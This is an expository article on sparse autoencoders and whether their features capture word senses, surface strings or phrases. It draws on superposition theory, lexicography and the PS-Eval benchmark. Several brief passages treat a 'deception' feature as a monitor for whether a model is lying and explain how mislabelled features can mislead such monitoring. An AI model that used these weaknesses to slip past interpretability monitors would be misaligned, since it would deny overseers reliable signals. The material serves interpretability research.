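# Do sparse dictionary features capture word senses, surface strings or compositional phrases?

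## What a sparse dictionary feature is and what it could stand for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break a language model's internal activity into parts, called features, that are simple enough for a person to inspect. One SAE may have thousands or millions of features, and many have a short label. Another language model usually writes the label based on texts that activate the feature. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work found features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, for subjects including deception, sycophancy and bias.

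A feature labeled "deception" may respond to the concept of deception or to something else, such as the word "lie" wherever it occurs or any text about fraud. Anyone who monitors the feature for signs that a model is lying needs to know which, and the way SAEs work doesn't determine this in advance.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector a layer computes for a token is called that layer's activation for the token. An activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, and 2,560 in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

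Each layer has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention passes information between tokens and the MLP then brings in new information to modify each token's vector. Because of attention, the token "space" has a different activation after "the astronauts walked in" than after "between his teeth was a". In models that generate text from left to right, only earlier tokens can provide this context. The activation can therefore contain the information that separates two meanings of a word, provided the clue came before the word.

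### Why single neurons are hard to read

That information is hard to find by reading the vector one number at a time. In the layers where the individual coordinates have a special role, researchers call each one a neuron, and most neurons are hard to describe simply. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

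A common explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a model represents each feature $i$ by a direction $W_i$ of length one, and adds up the directions of whatever is present, with strengths $x_i$. The activation is then $h = \sum_i x_i W_i$. A later layer can read feature $i$ back by projecting $h$ onto $W_i$:

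$$W_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \,(W_i \cdot W_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, but $n$ dimensions allow only $n$ such directions. Many more directions can be almost at right angles when $n$ is large. Using them causes some interference, but not much if each feature is rarely present, because most of the $x_j$ are then zero most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were often present, but stored more when they were rare, in directions that were not all at right angles. A model with more features than neurons must have some neurons that take part in several features, which would account for the mixture of citations and Korean.

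Superposition and polysemanticity are different, and one can occur without the other, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs, although nothing here is in superposition.

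"Polysemantic" is easy to confuse with "polysemous", the linguistic term for a word with several meanings. Minegishi and colleagues use "polysemantic" only for a model's activations and "polysemous" only for words. "Space" is polysemous because it can mean the region beyond the atmosphere or a gap. The neuron that responds to both citations and Korean is polysemantic, though no word with two meanings is involved. The two ideas overlap in a feature that is active on every occurrence of "space". It does a single thing if we treat it as a detector of a string, but several unrelated things if we treat it as a detector of a meaning. Researchers often praise SAE features as "monosemantic", but it is unclear from that word alone which of these descriptions they have in mind.

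### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition after the fact. It takes an activation $x$ from one layer of a finished model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary with many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. An encoder decides which entries to use, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

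$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, $b_{dec}$, from the activation. Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ belongs to one feature, and its dot product with the result measures how well the activation matches that feature's pattern. The offset $b_{enc}$ shifts each score up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The output, $f(x)$, has one number per feature, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's column of $W_{dec}$ by that feature's number, sums the results and adds $b_{dec}$ back. A feature is therefore a direction (its column) together with a number for how active it is. A public SAE for Gemma 3 4B turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features. The philosophical prompts in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) each activated an average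 of 10.9 of them.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small over a large sample of activations:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the sum of the feature activations, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) points out that without this penalty, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. Researchers also fix the columns of $W_{dec}$ at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to match, without reducing the number of active features.

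This is the ReLU version. TopK SAEs keep only the k highest scores, so they need no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) scaled them to 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each feature its own threshold, set scores below it to zero, and penalize the number of active features instead of the size of their scores.

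### What the loss leaves out

The loss has terms for accuracy and sparsity but none for words, senses or topics. The hope that features will still match meanings rests on an assumption about language, which *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains. A body of text covers many concepts, but each passage contains few, so a sparse code may work well if it gives each concept its own entry.

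Bricken and colleagues found dictionary features easier to interpret than neurons when an annotator scored both without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above about 8 seemed quite interpretable. But a feature that is active only on "the" in mathematical prose could also score well, so a high score is only weak evidence that a feature tracks a meaning.

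Good reconstruction is even weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading dictionary entries densely across the whole space, yet reveal no structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Explained variance can also overstate how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the variance in a model's activations while missing 33% of what remains once a single dominant direction is excluded. In models with such a direction, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a separately trained SAE, so the most prominent features were mostly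 accidents of one training run. Removing the direction before training largely fixes this.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, argue that token-by-token training rewards wording and formatting as well as meaning, since all of them help to rebuild an activation. They sampled 1,000 entries from a standard SAE for the model Qwen3.5-9B and checked whether the contexts that strongly activated each entry shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could fully explain. Only 17.2% passed, so a meaning is a poor default guess for an entry picked at random from that dictionary. The other 82.8% are not necessarily string detectors, because they include any entry with no clear description as either a concept or a surface rule.

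### What a feature could stand for

Labels already in circulation show the range. Peng and colleagues reprint "Something that ends in 'it'", "Rabbit", "Byzantine Empire" and "Can't answer". A feature might track any of the following:

- a string, that is, certain characters or tokens whatever they mean, such as every "space";
- a string in a certain context, such as "the" in mathematics (one dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", in different contexts);
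- a word sense, one of the meanings that a dictionary would list for a word, such as "space" for a gap;
- a fixed phrase that speakers learn as a unit, such as "kick the bucket" for dying;
- a composed phrase, whose meaning follows from its parts and how they combine, such as "kick the ball";
- a broader topic or behaviour, such as spaceflight or declining to answer.

Grindrod raises a further possibility, that each feature stands for only part of a word's meaning. A combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader, rather than a single feature, would then stand for the sense of "king".

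### Two tests

Wording and meaning mostly vary together in ordinary text, so it is weak evidence for which reading of a feature is right. Two kinds of experiment separate them. A discrimination test keeps the wording and changes the meaning, so a feature for one of the meanings should be active on that one only. In an invariance test, the wording changes but the meaning stays the same, so a feature for that meaning should be active on both versions. Bricken and colleagues had already judged features by two related measures, specificity (whether the supposed context is present when the feature is active) and sensitivity (whether the feature is active when the context is present).

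The table gives two hypotheses about a feature labelled "outer space", that it tracks the string "space" or that it tracks the outer-space sense of the word. The sentences in the upper row adapt a pair from the test set of Minegishi and colleagues. The adaptation moves "teeth" before "space" so that the model reads the clue first. It also removes "outer", because a feature that tracks the string "outer space" could otherwise be mistaken for one that tracks the sense.

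| | Meaning: outer space | Meaning: a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the word "space" | "The astronauts walked in space without a tether." String feature: active. Sense feature: active. | "Between his teeth was a space." String feature: active. Sense feature: silent. |
| Avoids the word | "The astronauts floated far above the atmosphere without a tether." String feature: silent. Sense feature: active. | "Between his teeth was a gap." String feature: silent. Sense feature: silent. |

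The upper row is the discrimination test and the left column is the invariance test. The hypotheses make the same prediction in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so researchers can distinguish between them only by looking at the top-right and bottom-left cells.

The two tests do not distinguish between all the readings on the list. A feature for "space" in texts about astronauts would be active only in the top-left cell, so it would pass the discrimination test and fail the invariance test. But a feature for the topic of spaceflight would be active in both cells on the left and pass both tests, just as a sense feature would. Separating those two requires a sentence with the right topic and the wrong sense, such as "The astronaut packed the tools tightly and left no space between them." On "space" in that sentence, a topic feature should be active and a sense feature should be inactive.

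The same tests apply to behaviours. Wang and colleagues use the example of backtracking, which means abandoning a plan in the middle of reasoning and is often signalled by "wait". A text can contain the cue without the behaviour, as in "Please wait by the entrance", or the behaviour without the cue, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which a language model writes both kinds of counterexample for a given feature. A paraphrase may have no single word at which to measure the feature, so the procedure uses the feature's highest activation anywhere in the text.

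A failed test counts against the description of one feature, but the model may still represent the distinction with another feature. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script that was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was active in those places.

### Why the strongest examples cannot decide

The usual way to find out what a feature does is to collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they share. Suppose 95% of the occurrences of "space" in a corpus mean outer space. If a feature responds to the string "space" regardless of meaning, ten randomly drawn occurrences will all mean outer space with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and anyone reading them would think the feature represents that sense. More examples from the same corpus help only slowly. A faster test is a sentence about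 the space between two teeth, because a feature for the string would be active on it and a feature for the outer-space sense would not.

A change of corpus can have the same effect. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an older Google model. In a set of questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described people taking documents and walkie-talkies out of cases and pockets. Each set looked coherent by itself. The neurons they annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. These were neurons, not SAE features, but the method of inferring meaning from top examples is the same.

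Looking only at a feature's strongest examples can also make it seem more selective than it is. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active.

Collecting more examples that activate a feature does not show where it fails to activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, and checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features that scored high on interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine examples, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. This test is easier to pass than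 an invariance test, because the new texts could reuse the original words. In the paper's example, every new text for a watermelon feature contains "watermelon", so a feature that responded only to that string would score perfectly.

The same problem affects feature labels, which can misdescribe what activates a feature. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", although a description covering every "stop" had scored highly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

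## What word senses are and how sharply they can be told apart

The discrimination and invariance tests both require someone to decide in advance whether two uses of a word share a meaning. Almost everyone would separate "space" as the region beyond the atmosphere from "space" as a gap, but professional dictionary writers disagree about many other words. How much a feature's score can show therefore depends on which words are in the test.

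### Homonymy and polysemy

The meanings of a word form can be unrelated (homonymy), as with the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money, or related (polysemy), as with "newspaper", which can mean the paper object that someone buys or the company that publishes it. Most linguists see a gradual transition between homonymy and polysemy.

Regular polysemy follows a pattern across many words. "Study", for example, can mean an investigation or the document that reports it. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, find similar shifts between an activity and its product in "discovery", "creation", "negotiation" and "sale". People who know the pattern can work out the second meaning without learning it for each word. An SAE might have one feature for documents that activates on all of these words, and no feature for "study" in particular.

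In an example from the same work, "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", either meaning of "study" is possible. Three lexicographers chose the document, because the next sentence mentions "the report". A model that processes text from left to right computes its activation for "study" before that clue appears. If a test finds no feature that separates the meanings there, the reason may be only the order of the words.

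### Tests for a separate sense

Context can also fill in details of a single meaning. Oiling a bike involves its mechanical parts and drying it involves its frame and saddle, but "bike" has the same sense in both cases. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 2008; first published in 1997) reviews the tests linguists use to tell this kind of generality from ambiguity.

The crossed-readings test is one of the more successful tests for ambiguity. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both women brought fish or that both brought medieval weapons, but not that they brought one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is true even if one man raised his right hand and the other his left, so "hand" is general rather than ambiguous. Speakers would have reached both conclusions without a test. The test is less helpful in unclear cases, where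 it is most needed. For example, it is hard to say whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" can mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food.

In the zeugma test, a single occurrence of a word has to carry two meanings, and if the sentence sounds absurd, the meanings are separate senses. "The bank was muddy and refused my loan" is absurd, so the test correctly separates the two meanings of "bank". But Kilgarriff, drawing on the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, points out that "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" is odd too. If oddness is enough for a separate sense, "newspaper" needs one sense for the copy, another for the company, and an unlimited number for the other things it can refer to. Changing the sentence can also change the result. "The newspaper in his briefcase has endorsed the mayor" sounds normal, although it was the copy that was in the briefcase and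 the company that endorsed the mayor. Kilgarriff cites work by Dirk Geeraerts showing that a change of context can make any of these tests give contradictory results.

### Sense inventories and agreement between annotators

Researchers who need labelled examples usually take the senses from an existing list, called a sense inventory. The standard one for English is WordNet, a lexical database with very fine distinctions between senses. It has one sense of "week" for any seven consecutive days and another for seven days starting on a Sunday. The verb "control" has eight senses, including commanding people, softening something and operating a machine.

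OntoNotes, a large collection of hand-annotated text, uses coarser senses and has only two for "control". To define them, a linguist sorts a word's WordNet senses into groups, and two annotators use the groups to label 50 sample sentences (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, *OntoNotes*, 2006). If the annotators agree on fewer than 90% of the sentences, the linguist revises the groups. The results can be surprising, as with one group for "drive" that includes both "drive a nail" and "He drives me mad".

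In *Number or Nuance*, Brown, Rood and Palmer compared WordNet and OntoNotes senses on the same sentences, about 70 for each of 40 verbs. Pairs of annotators agreed 56% of the time when they used WordNet senses and 91% when they used OntoNotes senses. The OntoNotes figure is high partly because linguists had already revised those senses to reach 90% agreement.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the gap arose because the longer WordNet lists overloaded people. They gave some annotators only the WordNet senses that belonged to the correct OntoNotes group, an average of 5.6 senses instead of 14.6. Agreement was 53% with the short list and 59% with the full one, not a significant difference. The fine distinctions between senses, rather than the length of the list, therefore caused the difficulty.

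Even experts often disagree about which sense a word has. Philippov and colleagues had three professional lexicographers label 363 items from a standard benchmark, and all three chose the same WordNet sense for 35.5% of them. When the researchers merged the senses into coarser groups of their own, agreement rose to 63.1%. These items were unusually hard, because the researchers had used language models to select ones whose existing labels looked doubtful. On the full corrected benchmark, the best language model chose the right sense 95.6% of the time when given the list of possible senses. Such a model must have information that distinguishes most senses, whether or not any single feature represents it.

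### Kilgarriff's argument

Kilgarriff thinks that the trouble lies with the idea of a word sense, and that better lists would not cure it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To know what a sense is, we need a way to tell which uses of the word belong to it. Kilgarriff takes this from the philosopher W. V. Quine's slogan "No entity without identity".
2. The linguists' tests do not provide one. They work for "pike" and "hand", but not for "beans". Some uses cannot even share a test sentence because their grammar differs, such as "eat" with and without an object.
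3. Psychological experiments do not provide one either. Hearing "bank" briefly speeds up the recognition of both "river" and "money", and a fraction of a second later context leaves only one of them active. This looks like a listener choosing between two senses. But in an experiment with "firm", contexts in which it meant "strict" still sped up "solid", while the reverse did not happen. The meanings were not independent alternatives.
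4. Dictionaries cannot settle the matter. Buyers expect a list of separate meanings, so lexicographers must provide one whatever the facts about the word. They often know that a different division would have been just as good.
5. What lexicographers actually do is sort examples of a word into clusters, and which differences are worth a new cluster depends on the purpose. The British National Corpus has 715 examples of "handbag" and related forms, and about 97% have the ordinary meaning. In others it is a weapon or a genre of dance music. A general dictionary can leave out the music, but a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would include it.

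Kilgarriff concludes that senses exist only relative to a purpose, and that the basic facts about a word are its individual uses. Hanks, who had written and edited definitions for more than 30 years, raises a similar doubt in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*

Kilgarriff's conclusion is milder than his title. He accepts that almost anyone interpreting a sentence about a pike needs to know whether it is a fish or a weapon. People would divide homonyms the same way for nearly every purpose, so the dependence of senses on purpose makes little practical difference for them, but it matters much more for polysemous words. The evidence for the second premise was also limited. Kilgarriff says that people's judgments on the tests seem unstable, but he bases this on preliminary investigations and notes that the literature had no careful studies of the question.

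### Coarser senses, graded ratings and clusters

One reply is to use coarser sense inventories. If people can agree on the OntoNotes senses of "control" 90% of the time, those senses seem real enough to work with. Kilgarriff could accept this, since getting annotators to agree is itself a purpose. But agreement wouldn't show that the coarse groups are the true meanings and the WordNet senses a mistake, since someone translating "drive a nail" and "drives me mad" into another language may well need different verbs.

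Another reply drops the assumption that each use has exactly one sense. In *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2009) asked annotators to rate how well each WordNet sense fitted a use of a word. In a second experiment, annotators rated how similar two uses were, without a list of senses. The ratings correlated with labels from earlier datasets, so they measured something real, but the way annotators used the senses weakened the case for sharp boundaries. The project page, *graded sense and usage annotation*, reports that the ratings also correlated with how much people's paraphrases of the word overlapped. This connects the ratings to the invariance test, which also relies on paraphrases.

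The zeugma test can also be graded. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) combined two uses of a word in one sentence and had people mark on a slider how acceptable the sentence was. In separate questions, people rated the similarity of the two uses on a 100-point scale. With graded ratings, a sentence that combines two uses of "newspaper" can be recorded as somewhat odd without anyone having to decide whether it is odd enough to indicate two senses.

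Another approach builds senses from annotators' ratings of sentence pairs. Annotators see two sentences with the same word and score its meanings from 1 for unrelated to 4 for identical. In the guidelines of *RuDSI* (2022), a Russian dataset, 2 generally means different but related senses, and 3 means the same sense with some variation. Each use of the word is a point in a graph, and the ratings are the weights of the lines between points. RuDSI has 24 such graphs with 35 uses each. Groups of uses with high ratings for one another form a sense, without a written definition. Kilgarriff says lexicographers group uses in a similar way. Someone still has to choose how to divide the graph. *NorDiaChange* (2022), a similar dataset for Norwegian, provides all the ratings so that other researchers can group the uses in their own way.

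### The Word-in-Context benchmark

Most of these datasets are awkward for scoring a model, and yes-or-no answers make scoring easier. In *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) introduced Word-in-Context, a benchmark with yes-or-no answers that does not require choosing from a list of senses. Each item is a pair of sentences or phrases that share a noun or verb, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The answer is no for "Justify the margins" and "The end justifies the means", and yes for "Air pollution" and "Open a window and let in some air". A system with one fixed vector per word can do no better than guess, because it represents both uses identically.

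The right answers still come from a sense inventory. The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of verbs. If the source gives two examples for the same sense, the pair counts as having the same meaning. To avoid very fine distinctions, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were immediate neighbours in WordNet's network or shared one of its 44 broad categories. They also allowed at most three test pairs per word. The final dataset has 5,428 pairs for training, 638 for development and 1,400 for testing.

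Four people each labelled 100 WiC test pairs without seeing the sense inventory, and they matched the official answers 79%, 79%, 80% and 82% of the time. On a sample of the pairs that the researchers had removed, two people averaged 57%, where guessing would give about 50%. The filtering helped, but an ordinary reader still disagrees with about one official answer in five. PS-Eval, the test set that Minegishi and colleagues built for SAEs, takes its pairs and labels from WiC, so a feature that tracked meaning exactly as one of these readers understands it could still be marked wrong on some pairs.

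In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), who include both creators of WiC, attribute much of the task's difficulty to its lack of a sense list. Without one, models can't tell how fine a distinction the annotators had in mind. In one pair of sentences, "club" meant a sporting or social club in one and a decision-making body in the other. The official answer was that the meanings were the same, because both are organised groups, but a model answered that they were different. When the researchers added the candidate senses to the prompt, six models' average accuracy on a coarse-grained version of the task rose from 78.5% to 84.9%. The definitions may also have helped by giving the models information about the word.

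They then examined 140 of the models' errors on a new fine-grained dataset. Human annotators judged that the model had been right in 76 of the 140 cases. Only 19 of the errors came from misunderstanding the word in one of the sentences. The annotators gave their own answer before reading the model's explanation, but the explanation may still have persuaded some of them, and most items had only one annotator. Even so, many errors on a test of this kind are disagreements about where one sense ends and another begins.

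### Sparse coding and the senses in a word vector

The idea that a sparse dictionary can separate senses is older than SAEs for language models. It began with methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. "Tie" has a single vector for the article of clothing, the drawn match and the act of fastening. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the senses:

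$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx a\, v_{\text{tie (clothing)}} + b\, v_{\text{tie (draw)}} + c\, v_{\text{tie (fastening)}}$$

The weights are nonnegative. Each vector on the right is the one a sense would have had if someone had labeled every "tie" in the corpus with its sense before training.

The explanation uses a simple model of text in which each point has a topic, represented by a vector $c$, and a word $w$ appears with probability proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$. Arora and colleagues prove that, in this model, we can get a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it and applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. Averaging over all occurrences of "tie" is the same as averaging over each sense separately and then weighting each average by how often that sense occurs. If two senses occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, their weights are $f_1/(f_1+f_2)$ and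 $f_2/(f_1+f_2)$, so a rare sense contributes little to the word's vector.

Knowing that the vector is a sum does not reveal its parts, because there are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum of others. Arora and colleagues got around this by breaking up the vectors of all words at once, using one shared dictionary:

$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w$$

The $A_j$ are the $m$ unit vectors in the dictionary, called atoms of discourse. For each word, at most $k$ of the weights $\alpha_{w,j}$ can be nonzero, and $\eta_w$ is the remaining error, which the algorithm makes as small as it can. There are far fewer atoms than words, so words must share them. For example, a clothing atom can help rebuild the vectors for "shoe", "jacket" and "tie".

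They used 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. Allowing more atoms per word tended to add ones unrelated to the word's senses. They chose the number of atoms by running the algorithm several times from different starting points. The runs found largely the same atoms, so merging their dictionaries added few new ones. Some SAEs are less consistent between runs, and their most prominent features mostly had no match in a second training run.

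The equation has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with atoms in place of features. *xSense* (2018) trained a sparse encoder on word vectors and compared its decoder matrix to these atoms.

The words nearest to each of the five atoms for "tie" show what the method recovers:

| Nearest words | Apparent subject |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | clothing |
| season, teams, winning | sports leagues |
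| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | football scores |
| wires, cables, wiring | electrical wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | opera |

The clothing atom matches one sense of "tie" well. Two atoms cover different parts of sport, where a drawn match would come up, but neither is specifically about draws. The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say the last one or two atoms for a word often are.

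Their most direct test of the weighted sum used artificial words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new word throughout the corpus, and trained a vector for it. They then compared this vector with the weighted sum predicted from the original words' vectors. With ten such pairs, the cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. It stayed above 0.7 even when the new words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. This is strong evidence for homonyms, because two random words are unrelated, like the two meanings of "bank", but much weaker evidence for polysemy, because the two meanings of "study" share many contexts.

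Another test resembled a police lineup. For each of 200 words, the algorithm received 20 lists of eight related words. Some described real senses of the word, and the rest belonged to other words. One correct list for "bat" included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". When the algorithm could choose four lists, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the real senses. Non-native English speakers performed similarly. But the algorithm used the word's full vector as well as its atoms. Arora and colleagues explain that the 2,000 atoms alone are too coarse, since WordNet has far more senses. Knowing the topic is also enough to recognise most of these lists, so the test provides little evidence about senses that occur within the same topic.

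This result also differs from the SAE case because a fixed word vector averages over every use of a word, so all of its common senses are present at once. An SAE usually takes an activation that already reflects the earlier words of one particular text. In a football report, a feature for the sporting sense of "tie" should be active and a feature for clothing should not. Arora and colleagues did not test anything like this, but their result suggests one way it could fail. A language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token, so some of the clothing sense may still be there in early layers, whatever the sentence is about.

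### When a mismatch is an error

Suppose a feature is active on "drive a nail" and inactive on "He drives me mad". It passes a discrimination test based on WordNet, which lists these as separate senses, but fails an invariance test based on OntoNotes, which puts them in one group. An SAE groups uses of a word in whatever way helps it reconstruct activations from a few features, so there is no reason to expect its groups to match those a lexicographer would choose for dictionary readers.

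A mismatch is much better evidence of a fault when people agree about the meanings. A feature labelled "financial institutions" that is active on mentions of muddy river banks has the wrong label under any reasonable inventory. In less clear cases, it would be fairer to compare the feature with the range of human answers than with a single official label. If half of the annotators think that two uses of "club" have the same meaning, it is not an error for a feature to be active on both.

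If a feature labelled "deception" activated on "lie down", that would be a plain error, because "lie" meaning to recline and "lie" meaning an untruth are homonyms. But people may reasonably disagree about whether a bluff in poker or a secret birthday party counts as deception. Before counting the feature's errors, anyone using it as a monitor has to decide which of these cases it should detect.

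## Whether features separate the senses of one word

A language model's activations for a word depend on the sentence, unlike the fixed word vectors that Arora and colleagues studied. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), an early work on these context-dependent vectors, Yun, Chen and colleagues describe each one as a sum of learned "transformer factors". The most direct test of SAEs is PS-Eval, which Minegishi and colleagues built from the yes-or-no pairs of WiC.

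### How PS-Eval works

PS-Eval has 1,112 pairs of contexts. The target word has the same meaning in both contexts for half the pairs and different meanings for the other half. Each target word is a single token for GPT-2 small. After each context, Minegishi and colleagues add the start of a new sentence, such as "The space means" on their conference slide, and take the target word's activation in that added text. By then the model has read the whole context, so it can use clues that come after the word's first occurrence. The drawback is that the added sentence mentions the word without using it, and is ungrammatical when the word is a verb ("The save means").

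They then find the most active feature in each context and check whether it is the same one. Each pair has one of four outcomes:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Different top features | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature, TP/(TP + FN). Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features, TN/(TN + FP). Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning, TP/(TP + FP). F1 combines recall and precision, and accuracy is the share of all pairs that are either TP or TN.

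As an invented example, suppose that 400 of the 556 same-meaning pairs and 300 of the 556 different-meaning pairs share a top feature. Recall is 400/556 = 0.72, precision is 400/700 = 0.57, and specificity is 256/556 = 0.46. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 800/1,256 = 0.64, and accuracy is 656/1,112 = 0.59.

A dictionary with one feature for each word, regardless of its sense, would have the same top feature in both contexts of every pair. Its recall would be 1, its precision 0.5 and its F1 0.67, even though it carried no information about senses. A dictionary in which one feature was always the most active, on every word, would get the same scores. If the top feature were random, two contexts would almost never share one, so specificity would be close to 1.

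The table compares these cases with results for three public SAEs, trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, layer 4 of the small research model Pythia 70M, and layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| Dictionary | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per word | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random top features | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Invented example | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
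| GPT-2 small | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Minegishi and colleagues warn that random features maximise specificity, and they recommend accuracy or F1 as safer measures. But F1 can mislead too. The invented dictionary has a lower F1 than the pure word detector, although its top feature depends on meaning and the word detector's doesn't. Accuracy puts them in the right order. Because the two halves of the test are equal in size, it depends only on the gap between two rates:

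$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - d)$$

Here $s$ is the share of same-meaning pairs with a common top feature, and $d$ is the share of different-meaning pairs with one.

For the GPT-2 dictionary, $s$ is 94% and $d$ is 62%. The top feature carries some information about the sense, but it is usually the same even when the meanings differ. For Gemma 2 2B the rates are 74% and 70%, so the top feature barely separates the senses. Minegishi and colleagues chose the words to suit GPT-2's tokens, and other models may split some of them into several tokens, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the larger model's features are worse. The labels also limit what any dictionary could score, since human readers matched only about 80% of WiC's official answers.

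### Dictionary size, activation functions and layers

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, by default on layer 4 of GPT-2 small with 24,576 features. Larger dictionaries mostly did better:

| Number of features | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, layer 4 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, layer 6 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

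They conclude that accuracy levels off at about 49,000 features. That fits layer 4, while at layer 6 it was still rising slightly.

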